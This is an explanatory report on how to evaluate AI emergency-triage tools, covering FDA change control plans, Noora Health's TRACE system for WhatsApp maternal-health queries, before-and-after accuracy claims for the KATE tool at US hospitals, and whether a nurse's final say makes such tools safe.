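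They also show that a tool can harm patients and still score well on accuracy. In their example, a hospital wants to spare dying cancer patients the side effects of radiotherapy, so it treats only those with the longest predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the shortest predicted survival, so they go untreated, even though their tumours respond best to radiotherapy. They die even sooner without it, which matches the model's prediction, so the model still looks accurate.

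A triage tool that predicts hospital admission could have a milder self-confirming effect. Suppose 50 of 100 flagged patients would have been admitted anyway, and doctors who see a high triage level admit 10 more to be safe. The tool's precision rises from 50% to 60% because the triage level influenced the doctors' decisions.

A tool's scores can also fall for ordinary reasons. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* cites a study that tracked four models across 1.83 million records over two and a half years and found that their performance declined gradually as patients changed. It also cites a simulation with 130,000 intensive-care admissions in which a model became less valid because it had changed the care patients received. Retraining is sensible in the first case but dangerous in the second, so the developer needs to know the cause of the decline first.

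Accounting for treatment's effect on outcomes requires a record of what treatment each patient got and when. Reviewers can also judge how urgent the patient was on arrival, which later treatment doesn't change. It also helps to count urgent treatments instead of deaths, as the Kaiser Permanente audit did, though a patient may get more treatment because the tool flagged them. The best comparison is with similar patients at a hospital that is still waiting to get the tool.

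### A fixed test set and its limits

A fixed test set is a group of past patients whose correct triage levels independent reviewers have already settled. The developer never uses these cases for training, and each new version of the tool has to triage the same patients. If the hospital collected the cases before it introduced the tool, neither nurses deferring to the tool nor successful treatment can have distorted the reviewers' answers.

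Developers can still make a test set unreliable by reusing it to choose between prompts. Suppose the set contains 100 emergencies, and an engineer tries 20 prompts that each truly catch 80% of emergencies and make unrelated mistakes. By luck alone, the best of the 20 will catch about 87 of the 100. If the engineer picks that prompt and reports its score, the hospital will expect it to catch 87% of emergencies when its true rate is 80%. Engineers should choose between prompts on one set of cases and keep another for the final test.

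The answers also go out of date. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* gives the example of sepsis, which international guidelines redefined in 2016. Models trained on the old definition performed erratically against the new one. A hospital therefore needs both old and recent cases, and should run the current version of the tool and its replacement on all of them. Otherwise it can't tell whether a lower score means a worse tool or harder cases.

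Old records cannot show how nurses will respond to an update. A new version might catch more emergencies when tested on those records but fewer in the department, if its explanations are so persuasive that nurses stop correcting its remaining mistakes.

### Approving updates in advance

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must authorize AI software that counts as a medical device, and a developer normally needs a new authorization for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Applying again for each retraining would be slow, so a December 2022 law allows a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews along with the device. The developer can then make the updates covered by the plan without applying again.

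FDA's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025) notes that it also explains when a change still needs a new application. *The AI in SaMD Trifecta* (April 2026), an overview by the law firm Maynard Nexsen, treats the guidance as current. FDA hasn't finalized its companion guidance on managing AI devices over their whole life, which is on the "B-list" of its agenda.

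A plan describes the specific changes the developer intends to make, explains how the developer will gather data, retrain the tool, and test and release the changes, and assesses the benefits and risks of those changes. In the December 2024 text of the guidance, FDA gives the hypothetical example of a hospital monitor whose maker wants fewer false alarms. The plan lets the maker retrain the model, provided that the new version gives significantly fewer false alarms and its sensitivity stays within an agreed margin of the original's.

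For a triage tool with 80% sensitivity and a margin of two points, that is a demanding test. To be reasonably sure that a new version with the same sensitivity hasn't fallen below 78%, the developer would need about 1,500 emergencies. At 31 per 1,000 patients, that means the records of roughly 50,000 people. (Running both versions on the same patients can reduce the number.)

FDA recommends testing each update against both the original version and the latest one. If each update only had to come within two points of the one before, five updates could lower sensitivity by ten points without any of them failing. If an update fails for reasons the developer can't resolve, the developer records the failure and doesn't release the update. FDA also asks whether there are criteria for going back to an earlier version, and how users will learn what has changed. It allows for automatic updates, but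 suggests that developers limit how much these can change the software.

Several of FDA's questions apply to nurses' labels. FDA asks developers who rely on clinicians for the reference standard how many took part, what information they saw and how they settled disagreements. It also asks whether errors in the reference standard are independent of the tool's errors or tend to coincide with them. The errors probably coincide if the nurses were looking at the tool's recommendation when they assigned the labels. Finally, FDA asks how developers will stop their engineers from learning too much about a test set that they use repeatedly.

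These are recommendations, and a developer may take another approach if FDA accepts it. Breaking an authorized plan is more serious, because the changed device could be illegal to sell. A hospital that used nurses' corrections to update a regulated tool directly would therefore need a plan that covered those changes, or good grounds for thinking them too minor to need one. Some triage software is not regulated as a device. Jagga and colleagues point out that FDA's 2022 guidance distinguished decision support software from regulated devices partly by whether clinicians could review the basis for each recommendation. For an unregulated tool, the hospital has to insist on the adjudicators, the random reviews and the test set.

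## What happened when nurses could correct a live triage system in India?

Noora Health teaches families in Indian hospitals how to care for mothers and newborns, then answers their questions on WhatsApp after they go home. Its nurses handle more than 50,000 medical queries a month, and their most urgent job is to spot people who need to go to a hospital immediately. A September 2026 paper by Jagga and colleagues describes two AI systems that flag possible emergencies for these nurses. The nurses could correct both systems, and the team built the second because they had so much trouble acting on the first one's mistakes.

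Noora Health's nurses can't see the patient, unlike nurses at a front desk. They have a short message and a patient record, so they know little that the software doesn't unless they write back and ask. They also have little time. According to Stanford Impact Labs' *Strengthening Maternal and Infant Care through GenAI Mobile Messaging*, a support team of 20 handles about 10,000 messages a day across India, Bangladesh and Indonesia. That is 500 messages each, or less than a minute per message in an eight-hour shift.

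Noora Health says on its project website that one aim of using AI is to help nurses and doctors answer the most urgent queries first. Nurses also read the messages that the software doesn't flag, so they still see an emergency it misses, but they may answer questions about diet first.

### The first system

The first system gave a large language model a list of danger signs and prompted it to decide whether each message was an emergency and explain its reasoning. Nurses could mark a flag as a false alarm or report an emergency the system had missed.

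The team could tell from a nurse's correction that an answer was wrong, but not why. To find out, someone had to read the model's reasoning message by message, which was unworkable at 50,000 queries a month. Every prompt change then needed its own full evaluation.

A list of danger signs also leaves out context that clinicians use to decide. Fever, for example, is an emergency in a newborn but usually not in an older child. Noora Health's clinicians accounted for such differences with a decision tree they had learned through training and experience, but nobody had written it down for the model. Meanwhile, false alarms accumulated because the team had tuned the system to avoid missing emergencies.

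### How TRACE reaches a decision

TRACE replaced the first system in June 2026. If a woman in her seventh month of pregnancy types "bachcha move nahi kar raha", for example, TRACE first uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, to translate the message into English as "the baby is not moving".

The team added this step because most patients type Indian languages in Roman letters, which language models handle badly. *Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025) tested leading models of the time on 3,156 real messages to an Indian maternal-health organization. The models' F1 scores, which combine sensitivity and precision, were 5 to 12 points lower for messages in Roman letters than for those in Indian scripts. One model's score for Kannada fell from 83.7% to 57.3%. The models often interpreted a message correctly but still gave it the wrong label, which is a reason to use them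 to translate messages but not to decide how to label them.

Next, a language model identifies the patient's symptoms using a vocabulary that the clinicians wrote. The vocabulary links 745 phrases patients use to 184 standard symptoms, and this patient's message matches "reduced fetal movement". The model also notes any context in the message, such as the stage of pregnancy or the baby's age.

Ordinary software then applies the clinicians' 231 rules to the symptoms, the context and the patient's record. Of these rules, 141 need only a symptom, such as a seizure, which is an emergency for any patient. The other 90 also need a second symptom or a particular context. Reduced fetal movement, for example, is an emergency in the second or third trimester but not in the first, when a mother wouldn't yet expect to feel the baby move. TRACE therefore flags this message. Burning urination in pregnancy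 is an emergency only if the woman also has a fever.

The language model never decides whether a message is an emergency, and the same symptoms and context always produce the same answer. This design is close to what Meehl recommended, except that TRACE's rules come from clinicians' judgement rather than from the outcomes of past cases.

Nurses and in-house doctors review the flagged messages and have the final say.

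### One mistake, traced to its cause

One of the messages TRACE missed reported that a pregnant woman's blood pressure had risen to 167, a level that can lead to a seizure or a stroke in pregnancy. The translation was fine, and the language model had correctly extracted "severe hypertension" and identified the patient as pregnant. But the rule for severe hypertension applied only to women enrolled in the high-risk pregnancy programme, and this patient was enrolled under general health. The clinicians had made the rule too narrow, and the fix was to widen it to every pregnancy.

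One false alarm came from an error by the language model. A woman five months pregnant asked what to do if there was swelling on the baby's lungs, and the model recorded her as having trouble breathing. The rule on breathlessness was correct, so this mistake went to the engineers. If the clinicians had weakened the rule instead, they would have put women who really couldn't breathe at risk.

A new rule can add false alarms, so Jagga and colleagues are too optimistic when they say that clinicians can add rules without causing regressions, meaning new mistakes in cases the system used to get right. Some repairs are riskier than adding a rule. Another false alarm involved a woman who was still bleeding a month after a caesarean, and the proposed fix was to narrow the rule on bleeding after birth. If the clinicians narrow it too far, TRACE will miss dangerous bleeding. In a fourth case, TRACE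 missed a woman who was past her due date because its vocabulary didn't include that symptom. Adding it could change how the language model interprets other messages, just as editing a prompt can.

All four examples come from a set of messages that clinicians had labelled for development, not from nurses' corrections in live use. The paper gives no example of a nurse's correction that led to a new rule.

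### The test on 427 messages

The team tested both systems on 427 real messages that it hadn't used to adjust the prompts. The clinicians labeled 147 of these messages as emergencies. The team also tested an in-between version, which kept the first system's design but replaced its list of danger signs with the clinicians' written rules. The counts in the table are calculated from the published rates.

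| | Emergencies caught | Emergencies missed | False alarms | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First system | 83 | 64 | 44 | 0.565 | 0.654 |
| First system with written rules | 123 | 24 | 87 | 0.837 | 0.586 |
| TRACE | 119 | 28 | 73 | 0.810 | 0.620 |

TRACE caught 36 more emergencies than the first system and raised 29 more false alarms. The rise in sensitivity is too large to attribute to chance, but the fall in precision could be due to chance. Total mistakes fell only from 108 to 101, but this is a clear improvement for a service where missing an emergency is much worse than raising a false alarm.

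Nearly all of it came from the written rules. The in-between version used the same language model and the same translations as the first system, and its sensitivity was 0.837. TRACE caught four fewer emergencies than that version and raised 14 fewer false alarms, and either difference could be chance. The test therefore shows that the clinicians' explicit rules improved the score. It doesn't show that splitting triage into steps made it more accurate, and Jagga and colleagues don't claim that it did. They prefer TRACE because people can find its mistakes. (They also call its higher running cost a genuine obstacle to growth. By their figures, 50,000 queries cost about $47 with TRACE and $30 with the in-between version, not counting translation.)

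Some of the gain may have come from flagging more messages. The first system flagged 127 of the 427 messages, and TRACE flagged 192. Randomly flagging another 65 of the messages the first system left unflagged would have caught about 14 more emergencies, and TRACE's gain was much larger. But a fairer comparison would have been with the first system instructed to be more cautious, which the team didn't include.

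The labels are another reason for caution, because the two clinicians who assigned them agreed on only 83% of messages across the whole dataset. TRACE matched the final label on 76% of the test messages. The labels and the rules also reflect the same in-house protocol, so a system that follows the protocol more closely will score higher on this test even where the protocol is wrong about who needs a hospital.

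The test also doesn't show whether TRACE triages better than a nurse, because nobody asked nurses to triage the same messages without it. *MATRI*, the other Indian maternal-health assistant, reached a sensitivity of 86.7% on 150 messages, but that result isn't directly comparable with TRACE's because the messages and labels were different.

TRACE's sensitivity may also vary between groups of patients. It caught about 29 of 32 emergencies in high-risk pregnancies but only 41 of 54 in routine antenatal care. Among women who had recently given birth, almost half of its flags were false alarms. These groups are small, so the differences might not appear in a larger test.

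### Three months of live use

Between June and the paper's publication, TRACE triaged 152,421 queries and flagged 28,535 of them (18.7%) as emergencies. Nurses marked 17.8% of the flags, about 5,100, as false alarms.

In the test, 38% of TRACE's flags were false alarms. At that rate, about 10,800 of the live flags would be false alarms. The test was small, so the figure could be anywhere from about 9,400 to 12,200, but even the low end is far above the nurses' count.

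| 28,535 live flags | Using the test's precision | As nurses marked them |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 10,800 | 5,100 |
| True emergencies | 17,700 | 23,500 |
| Precision | 62% | 82% |

Live messages may be easier to sort than the test messages were. In the test, TRACE wrongly flagged 26% of the messages that weren't emergencies. In live use, it flagged only 18.7% of all messages, including real emergencies, so either the messages or TRACE must have changed. This doesn't prove that its live precision is higher, because emergencies are probably rarer among live messages than in the test, where they made up a third, though nobody has published the live share. If TRACE still catches 81% of emergencies, the nurses' count implies that about 19% of live messages are emergencies, while the test's precision implies about 14%.

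The clinicians may also have improved TRACE since the test. They have added 48 rules, and if these mostly catch real emergencies, a smaller share of flags will be false alarms.

Another possibility is that the nurses left many false alarms unmarked. A nurse with less than a minute per message may not correct a wrong flag, and may also trust the flag over their own judgment. Jagga and colleagues treat the nurses' overrides as a noisy signal. If the system was as precise in live use as in the test, nurses did not mark more than half of the false alarms.

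Finally, nurses can learn things that the clinicians who labelled the test messages couldn't. If a woman writes that she is still bleeding, a nurse can ask how much, and the answer may show that what looked like a false alarm from the message alone is an emergency.

More than one of these explanations could be true, and the published figures don't show which. Clinicians could label a random sample of 200 of the flagged messages, which would be enough to distinguish a precision of 62% from one of 82%. At two minutes a message, this would take each clinician less than seven hours. Noora Health's agreements with Indian governments forbid it from sending patient data to commercial labelling companies, so clinicians who already have little spare time would have to do the work.

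We also can't tell whether TRACE solved the problem nurses had with the first system, because we don't have that system's live false-alarm rate, but false alarms went up on the test messages.

### Missed emergencies and the 48 new rules

There is even less evidence on missed emergencies. Nurses "did not report more missed emergencies than before", but the paper gives no number for either period. Its abstract makes the stronger claim that missed emergencies did not increase.

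Even the weaker version is a little disappointing. On the test messages, TRACE missed 56% fewer emergencies than the first system, so nurses should have noticed a large drop in missed emergencies. Perhaps they did and the paper doesn't mention it, or perhaps they report so few misses that even a large drop would be hard to see. If TRACE's live sensitivity is 0.81, it has failed to flag between 4,000 and 5,500 emergencies since June. Nurses will have recognized many of these when they reached the messages, but some patients will have waited longer than they should have.

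Clinicians are using their power to change the system, and have added 48 rules, almost four a week, without needing the engineers. Jagga and colleagues offer this as evidence that errors are now corrected faster, but the evidence would be stronger if they had reported how long a correction took under each system. They don't say how many of the 48 rules came from nurses' corrections, and they haven't published a new accuracy measurement since clinicians added the rules. The sensitivity of 0.810 therefore applies to the version they tested, and the current version could be better or worse. The researchers are now setting up a process to check whether nurses' overrides are clinically right.

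No one has independently checked the results. All but one of the paper's authors work for Noora Health. The other works for The Agency Fund, which has backed, as an accelerator project, Noora Health's plans to sort messages by urgency.

### What happened to the patients

There are no results yet on whether TRACE has improved anyone's health. A randomized trial of the messaging service was done well before TRACE existed. Johnston, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *A mobile messaging service for families on postnatal knowledge and practices*, compared 15 Indian hospitals that promoted the service to new mothers in 2021 and 2022 with nine that didn't. The service improved seven of the 11 care practices they examined, including skin-to-skin contact with the baby. Newborns in the two groups had similar rates of complications. Mothers offered the service reported slightly more complications of their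 own, perhaps because the messages had taught them what to look for.

The researchers could not judge whether the question-and-answer part of the service, where TRACE is now used, had any effect, because only 477 mothers remembered asking a question.

Noora Health is planning another randomized trial, this time of the whole WhatsApp chatbot. If mothers and babies do better, the trial may not show whether the triage, the answers or the reminders were responsible. Stanford Impact Labs is also funding a study of how AI affects the service's response times and patients' health. For triage, the most useful result would be how long nurses take to answer real emergencies, including those that TRACE doesn't flag.

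## What does a rise in accuracy after launch show?

Hospitals that adopt a triage tool sometimes report that accuracy rose afterward. These reports usually rest on before-and-after studies with no comparison group, like the one at Yale New Haven. Two hospital groups have reported before-and-after figures for Mednition's tool KATE, which works out its own ESI level while the nurse triages.

### Two hospital groups that adopted KATE

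UMass Memorial Medical Center in Worcester, Massachusetts, began piloting KATE on two campuses in February 2023. The nurse chooses the triage level, and an alert appears only if KATE's level is different. According to TechTarget's *Using AI to support nurses managing ED triage*, experienced nurses worried that the software would make mistakes and that they would be liable. Managers worked with the Massachusetts Nurses Association and the local bargaining committee, and promised that nurses would keep the final say and wouldn't get into trouble for overriding KATE. In April 2025, UMass Memorial Health announced that it was extending the tool to five more emergency departments, bringing the total to seven.

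Ken Shanahan, the medical center's senior director of emergency medicine, told TechTarget that the accuracy of ESI levels started at around 55% and had risen to "65%, 70%". Worcester Business Journal's *Since becoming first in nation to implement new emergency room AI program*, written nearly 18 months after the launch, gives a rise from 55% to 65%. None of these accounts explains who decided which level was correct, how many patients they checked, or whether they had seen KATE's answer. The number of patients matters because a rise from 55% to 65% could easily be chance if the hospital checked 100 charts from each period, but would be hard to attribute to chance if it checked 400 from each.

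Shanahan also described individual cases. In one, on KATE's first day, a patient arrived with the same complaint as in a case the hospital had formally investigated. The nurse made the same mistake, KATE flagged it, and the nurse corrected the level. This is decent evidence that an alert can catch an error, and that the hospital's corrective plan after the investigation hadn't been enough. But it doesn't show how often KATE catches errors or how often its alerts are wrong, because staff are much more likely to describe an alert that helped than a false alarm.

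Inspira Health, which runs four hospitals in southern New Jersey, introduced KATE in mid-2024. Among patients with high-risk symptoms, under-triage fell from 51.1% to 39.9%, according to figures Inspira's managers gave at a discussion that Mednition co-hosted. *AI and triage redesign*, a sponsored article in Becker's Hospital Review, reports these figures but doesn't explain how Inspira identified under-triage. It gives an under-triage rate of 23.2% for all patients before KATE, but no rate for all patients afterwards.

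### KATE's original test

The most detailed evidence on KATE's accuracy predates both programmes. Ivanov, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Emergency Department ESI Acuity Assignment Using Machine Learning*, trained KATE on visits to two US hospitals in 2015 and 2016. To test it, they drew 800 records at random, and three clinicians each assigned an ESI level without seeing the nurse's. The clinicians discussed their disagreements and dropped 71 records that were too incomplete or that they couldn't agree on. Their levels for the other 729 became the reference standard.

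| | KATE | Nurses |
|---|---|---|
| Correct level, all patients | 75.9% | 59.8% |
| Correct level, patients who belonged in level 2 | 80.0% | 41.4% |
| Under-triage | 9.7% | 19.8% |
| Over-triage | 14.4% | 20.4% |

The comparison somewhat favours KATE, even though clinicians set the correct answers and the developers kept the 729 records out of its training. The clinicians and KATE both worked from the written record, so a nurse who chose a level because of how the patient looked could be marked wrong. The study's clinical team had also corrected thousands of the levels in KATE's training data, so KATE may have learned that team's habits as well as the ESI. Mednition paid for the study, and all but one of the authors were its employees or contractors.

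No nurse saw KATE's answers during the test, so it can't show what nurses do with them. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* nevertheless cites KATE's lead over nurses as evidence that combining AI with the ESI improves triage, although the test did not combine them. Mednition advertises a "2x improvement" in identifying high-risk patients, without showing where the figure comes from. In the 2020 study, KATE found nearly twice as many level 2 patients as unaided nurses did. But at Inspira, where nurses were using KATE, the share of high-risk patients who were not under-triaged rose from 48.9% to 60.1%, a relative increase of 23%.

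Since then, no team independent of Mednition appears to have published a test of KATE. A later study by Lisa Wolf, one of the original authors, and a Mednition data analyst examined more than 9,600 records of patients with heart attacks or heart failure. The Emergency Nurses Association's *ENA Study* (2023), which announced the results, says hospitals may comply better with national standards of care when triage is more accurate. The abstract of *The Relationship Between Accurate Triage and Core Measures Compliance* (2024) reports a strong positive correlation between accurate triage and mortality. Taken literally, this means more patients died where triage was more accurate. Perhaps a high score on the mortality measure meant fewer deaths, or perhaps the sickest patients were the easiest to triage correctly. The study measured correlations and didn't compare nurses with and without KATE.

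### Whose accuracy rose?

A rise in accuracy can come from the tool, the nurse or the two working together. When Ivanov and colleagues corrected the levels in KATE's training data, the tool's accuracy on the 729 test records improved by 6.75% without nurses learning anything new. TRACE's gain on Noora Health's 427 test messages also came from the software alone.

The figures from UMass Memorial and Inspira seem to describe the final triage level, which the nurse chose after any alert. Several changes could produce the same final figure. The table shows three, with invented numbers of correct levels per 1,000 patients.

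| | Tool alone | Nurse before any alert | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | 700 | 550 | 550 |
| Nurses have learned to triage better | 700 | 650 | 650 |
| Alerts correct the nurses' mistakes | 700 | 550 | 650 |
| Nurses ignored the first version, but an update gives better alerts | 780 | 550 | 650 |

If accuracy rose because nurses learned, the gain will last when the software is down, and a training course might have produced it instead. If it rose because of the alerts themselves, the gain will disappear whenever they stop. If it rose because an update improved the alerts, that is evidence that the new version is better, but not that the hospital was right to buy the old one.

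KATE alerts only after the nurse enters a level, so a hospital that saves both the first level and the final one can tell these cases apart. The first level isn't quite a measure of unaided skill, because a nurse who knows that KATE will check it may enter it less carefully, or more carefully to avoid an alert. An older paper, *Development and validation of a practical machine-learning triage algorithm*, measured people and software together. The mis-triage rate for critically ill patients was 0.9% when staff had help from a machine-learning tool, against 1.2% with the usual system.

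Recorded levels can also become more accurate without anyone getting better at spotting sick patients. Shanahan told Worcester Business Journal that nurses had sometimes given patients a less urgent level than they needed to get them into a fast-moving area, where a clinician would see them sooner. These nurses knew the level was wrong. Shanahan says KATE's alerts ended this practice and so kept patients who needed hours of care from clogging the fast area. That is a benefit, but it came from a change in how nurses used the scale rather than in how they judged patients.

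### Other reasons for a rise

Accuracy can rise because the mix of patients changes, since some triage levels are harder to get right than others. In the 2020 study, nurses chose correctly for 76.9% of the patients who belonged in level 3 but only 22.8% of those who belonged in level 5. Suppose a walk-in clinic opens nearby and takes many of the minor cases, so that 100 of every 1,000 patients at the hospital now belong in level 3 instead of level 5. Nurses who are as accurate as before at each level would get 54 more of those 1,000 patients right. Their overall accuracy would rise from 59.8% to about 65%, a gain of roughly five points, compared with 10 to 15 at UMass Memorial.

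Both hospital groups say that KATE improved nurses' records. At UMass Memorial, for example, it can flag a heart rate of 18 entered by a nurse who swapped the heart and breathing rates. Better records help patients, but they can also change which triage level reviewers think is correct if the reviewers judge it from the record.

At Inspira, KATE's predictions covered 80% of emergency records before the launch and more than 90% afterwards. If Inspira counted under-triage only where KATE had made a prediction, the rates before and after are for different sets of patients. Suppose Inspira counted 800 of every 1,000 high-risk patients before the launch and 900 afterwards. At the later rate of 39.9%, 359 of the 900 were under-triaged. If none of the extra 100 patients were under-triaged, the rate among the other 800 would be 44.9%, compared with 51.1% before the launch. The extra records could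 therefore explain at most five points of the 11-point fall, provided that the other patients were similar in both periods.

Staff turnover can raise accuracy after launch even if the tool has no effect. In KATE's original test, nurses at the two hospitals worked without a tool, and those at one were correct 64.7% of the time, compared with 54.8% at the other. Which nurses are on duty may therefore affect accuracy as much as the tool does. UMass Memorial had lost nurses to travel-nursing agencies and hired travelling nurses to replace them. If such temporary staff covered half the shifts and chose the right level 48% of the time, while permanent nurses managed 62%, the department would average 55%. Its accuracy would rise to 62% once permanent nurses covered every shift, with or without the software.

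TechTarget mentions other quality improvement projects in UMass Memorial's emergency department while KATE was in use. Inspira created two new nursing roles, one to manage patient flow and one to look after the sickest patients, and used a dashboard of each nurse's performance to plan extra teaching. The American Hospital Association's *How Adventist Health Glendale Achieved 90% Sepsis Compliance with AI* describes a California hospital that raised its compliance with a national measure of sepsis care from 54% to 90%, but it used both KATE and a new nurse-led protocol, so nobody can tell how much of the 36-point rise came from each.

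Teaching alone can raise triage accuracy as much as it rose at any of these hospitals. In *Improving the Accuracy of ED Triage Using the Australasian Triage Scale*, Mohamed, Abdulaziz and colleagues (2026) checked the triage of 434 patients at an Egyptian hospital before a three-week programme of lectures, bedside coaching, pocket cards and posters, and of another 434 afterwards. The share of patients given the correct triage level rose from 73.8% to 90.6%, with no AI. But this was also a before-and-after study. The nurses knew that auditors were checking them, and there was no independent, blinded check of the correct levels, so some of the 16.8-point rise may not be real or may not last. In *Effect of triage training on nurses with Emergency severity index*, nurses triaged more accurately after a course but had lost part of the gain by the third round of testing. A hospital that buys software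 and runs a course in the same month could easily credit the software with the course's effect, especially if it measures accuracy only once.

**Regression to the mean** is the tendency for an unusually bad result to be followed by a more ordinary one, because some of what made it bad was temporary. Hospitals often buy a tool just after such a result. *Facing ED headwinds, UMass Memorial found relief in triage overhaul*, in Becker's Hospital Review, lists the pressures on the hospital when it chose KATE: Covid surges, a strike at another local hospital, and a new care-at-home programme that had drawn experienced staff away from the emergency department.

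The hospital's 55% was also about five points below the national average of roughly 60% that the Worcester Business Journal quotes. If half of that shortfall was temporary, accuracy would have recovered to 57.5% with no tool. Regression can bring a hospital back to its own usual level but not carry it far beyond, so a lasting rise to 70% would need another explanation. (The national average comes from a journal article and may well be the 59.8% from KATE's original test, in which case it describes two hospitals about a decade ago.)

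The Worcester Business Journal says that accuracy rose after UMass Memorial introduced KATE and "updated its ESI". If this means that the hospital moved from version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index to version 5, released in 2023, the reference standard for a correct triage level may have changed between the two measurements.

The standard used to define a mistake can affect measured accuracy more than anything nurses do. Inspira's under-triage rate of 23.2% before KATE is seven times the 3.3% in the Kaiser Permanente audit, though close to the 19.8% that the clinicians found in KATE's original test. Nurses in New Jersey are very unlikely to be seven times worse than nurses in California, so most of the difference must come from how each group defined a mistake. A hospital that changed its definition halfway through a study could report a large rise or fall in accuracy even if its triage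 stayed the same.

### Scoring nurses against the tool

A hospital that uses its triage tool's own levels as the reference standard measures only how often nurses' final levels agree with the tool's, even if a manager calls the result accuracy. This standard is the easiest to use because the tool produces a level for nearly every patient and nobody has to review charts.

Suppose nurses and a tool assign the same triage level to 550 of 1,000 patients before the alerts begin. Afterwards, nurses switch to the tool's level for 150 patients they would previously have given a different level, and agreement rises to 700. Reviewers who have seen neither the nurses' levels nor the tool's then decide the correct level for those 150.

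| The 150 patients whose level changed | Patients | Effect on agreement | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool was right, nurse was wrong | 60 | +60 | +60 |
| Nurse was right, tool was wrong | 60 | +60 | −60 |
| Both were wrong | 30 | +30 | 0 |
| Total | 150 | +150 | 0 |

The other 850 levels are unchanged. The hospital would report that accuracy had risen from 55% to 70%, even though nurses had corrected 60 mistakes and made 60 new ones. If the nurses had been right about 75 of the 150 patients and the tool about 45, agreement would still rise by 15 points, but true accuracy would fall by three points.

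It isn't far-fetched to think that nurses could be right in 60 of 150 disagreements. While preparing KATE's training data, Ivanov and colleagues had clinicians review 19,652 records on which an early version of KATE and the nurse disagreed. The clinicians upheld the nurse's level in 40.5% of them, which would be 61 out of 150. With KATE as the reference standard, every one of those 7,970 correct levels would have counted as a nurse's mistake. (KATE wasn't necessarily right about the rest, because a clinician could choose a third level. The corrected version was also more accurate than the one in these disagreements.)

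There is no evidence that UMass Memorial or Inspira scored its nurses this way. Neither has publicly explained its method, so a hospital considering KATE should ask who decided the correct triage level and whether that person could see the level KATE suggested. The Yale New Haven study in NEJM AI avoided this problem by scoring nurses' levels against later death or intensive care, outcomes that don't depend on whether the nurse agreed with the tool.

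### How to isolate the tool's effect

To compare accuracy before and after launch, a hospital first needs a fixed reference standard. It could draw 400 charts at random from each period, remove the dates, the triage level the nurse assigned and any trace of the tool, and shuffle them together. Three clinicians would then each assign levels to all 800 charts using the same version of the ESI handbook. At two minutes a chart, this would take them 80 hours in total. Hiding the period keeps reviewers from favouring the new system, and using one version of the handbook prevents a change in the rules from appearing as a gain in accuracy.

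Some researchers save time by reviewing only the cases in which the software and the clinician disagree. In *Safety and accuracy of AI in triaging patients in the emergency department*, a study at a hospital in Riyadh, ChatGPT and an emergency physician each chose a triage level, and a consultant decided the cases in which they differed, without seeing either answer. This is a fair way to settle who was right in those cases, but it can't measure total accuracy, because nobody checks the cases in which both chose the same wrong level.

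If the hospital has logged the model version behind each recommendation, it can also run the old and new versions on the same 800 charts to see how much of a change in accuracy came from the software. Before launch, it can run the tool for a few months without showing nurses the recommendations, and measure the accuracy of the tool and of unaided nurses on the same patients. Inspira must have had similar data, since KATE was making predictions for 80% of its records before the rollout.

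None of this accounts for a clinic opening nearby, a change of staff or a training course in the same month. To account for those, the hospital needs to compare departments that have the tool with similar ones that don't, over the same months. Suppose accuracy rises from 55% to 65% in departments with the tool and from 57% to 63% in similar departments still waiting for it. Six of the ten points would probably have come without the tool, so the tool would account for the other four.

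In a stepped-wedge trial, a health system introduces a tool to one department after another in random order. *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* reports a trial of this kind at four stroke centres in the Houston area, in 2021 and early 2022, of software that checks brain scans for blocked arteries. The researchers decided it wasn't feasible to randomize individual patients, because so many staff share in urgent stroke care that uncertainty about whether an alert would come could itself do harm.

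UMass Memorial's expansion to five more departments was an opportunity for such a trial, although five is a small number and nurses who move between departments would carry over what they had learned. The announcement from UMass Memorial Health doesn't mention such a comparison. Multi-site testing of any sort is uncommon, and *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments* criticizes the studies it reviewed for doing so little of it.

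Finally, a hospital should report under-triage and over-triage separately. The table shows why, again with invented numbers.

| Per 1,000 patients | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct level | 550 | 650 |
| Under-triage | 200 | 230 |
| Over-triage | 250 | 120 |

Accuracy has risen by ten points, entirely because nurses now move fewer patients to a more urgent level, and 30 more patients are waiting longer than they should. UMass Memorial's published figures would look the same if the opposite had happened. Inspira reports fewer high-risk patients in the less urgent levels, but nurses could achieve that by rating everyone as more urgent, and Inspira hasn't said what happened to over-triage.

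## Is a tool safe because a person makes the final decision?

A hospital with no good evidence that a tool improved its triage can still say that a nurse makes the final decision. California and the European Union rely partly on the same reassurance when they require tools and hospitals to allow human judgement. *Nurse-led digital triage and health literacy navigation* calls the nurse "the counterweight" to the built-in limits of AI triage, if nurses know enough about AI to challenge it. The reasoning is that an emergency goes unnoticed only if both the tool and the nurse miss it, which should happen much less often than a miss by either one.

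### Two chances to catch an emergency

Suppose 100 critically ill patients come to a department where the tool flags 85 and misses 15. A nurse working without the tool would miss 20 of the 100. If she also misses 20% of the 15 the tool missed, only 3 patients end up in the slow queue.

To get that result, the nurse has to judge the 15 patients the tool misses as carefully as she would without it. She also has to accept all 85 correct warnings, which is hard because 17 of them are for patients who don't look critically ill to her and whom she would have missed on her own. She must therefore trust the tool about those 17 and overrule it about others it rates as routine, with nothing on the screen to show which ratings are wrong.

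Now suppose the tool's reassurance makes her miss half of the 15, or 7.5 on average. If she also rejects 5% of the 85 correct warnings, that adds 4.25, for a total of 11.75.

| Per 100 critically ill patients | Missed by the tool and the nurse | Flagged by the tool, dismissed by the nurse | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse without the tool | – | – | 20 |
| Tool without a nurse | 15 | 0 | 15 |
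| Nurse judges independently and accepts every correct warning | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Tool's reassurance makes her miss half | 7.5 | 0 | 7.5 |
| She also rejects 5% of correct warnings | 7.5 | 4.25 | 11.75 |

The nurse still improves on the tool, but by 3.25 patients instead of 12. If she rejected 9% of the correct warnings, the tool would miss slightly fewer emergencies without her. At 15%, the two together would miss slightly more than she would with no tool at all. (The table leaves out false alarms. A nurse who rejects warnings will also remove some of those, which is usually why she rejects them.)

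### When the advice is wrong

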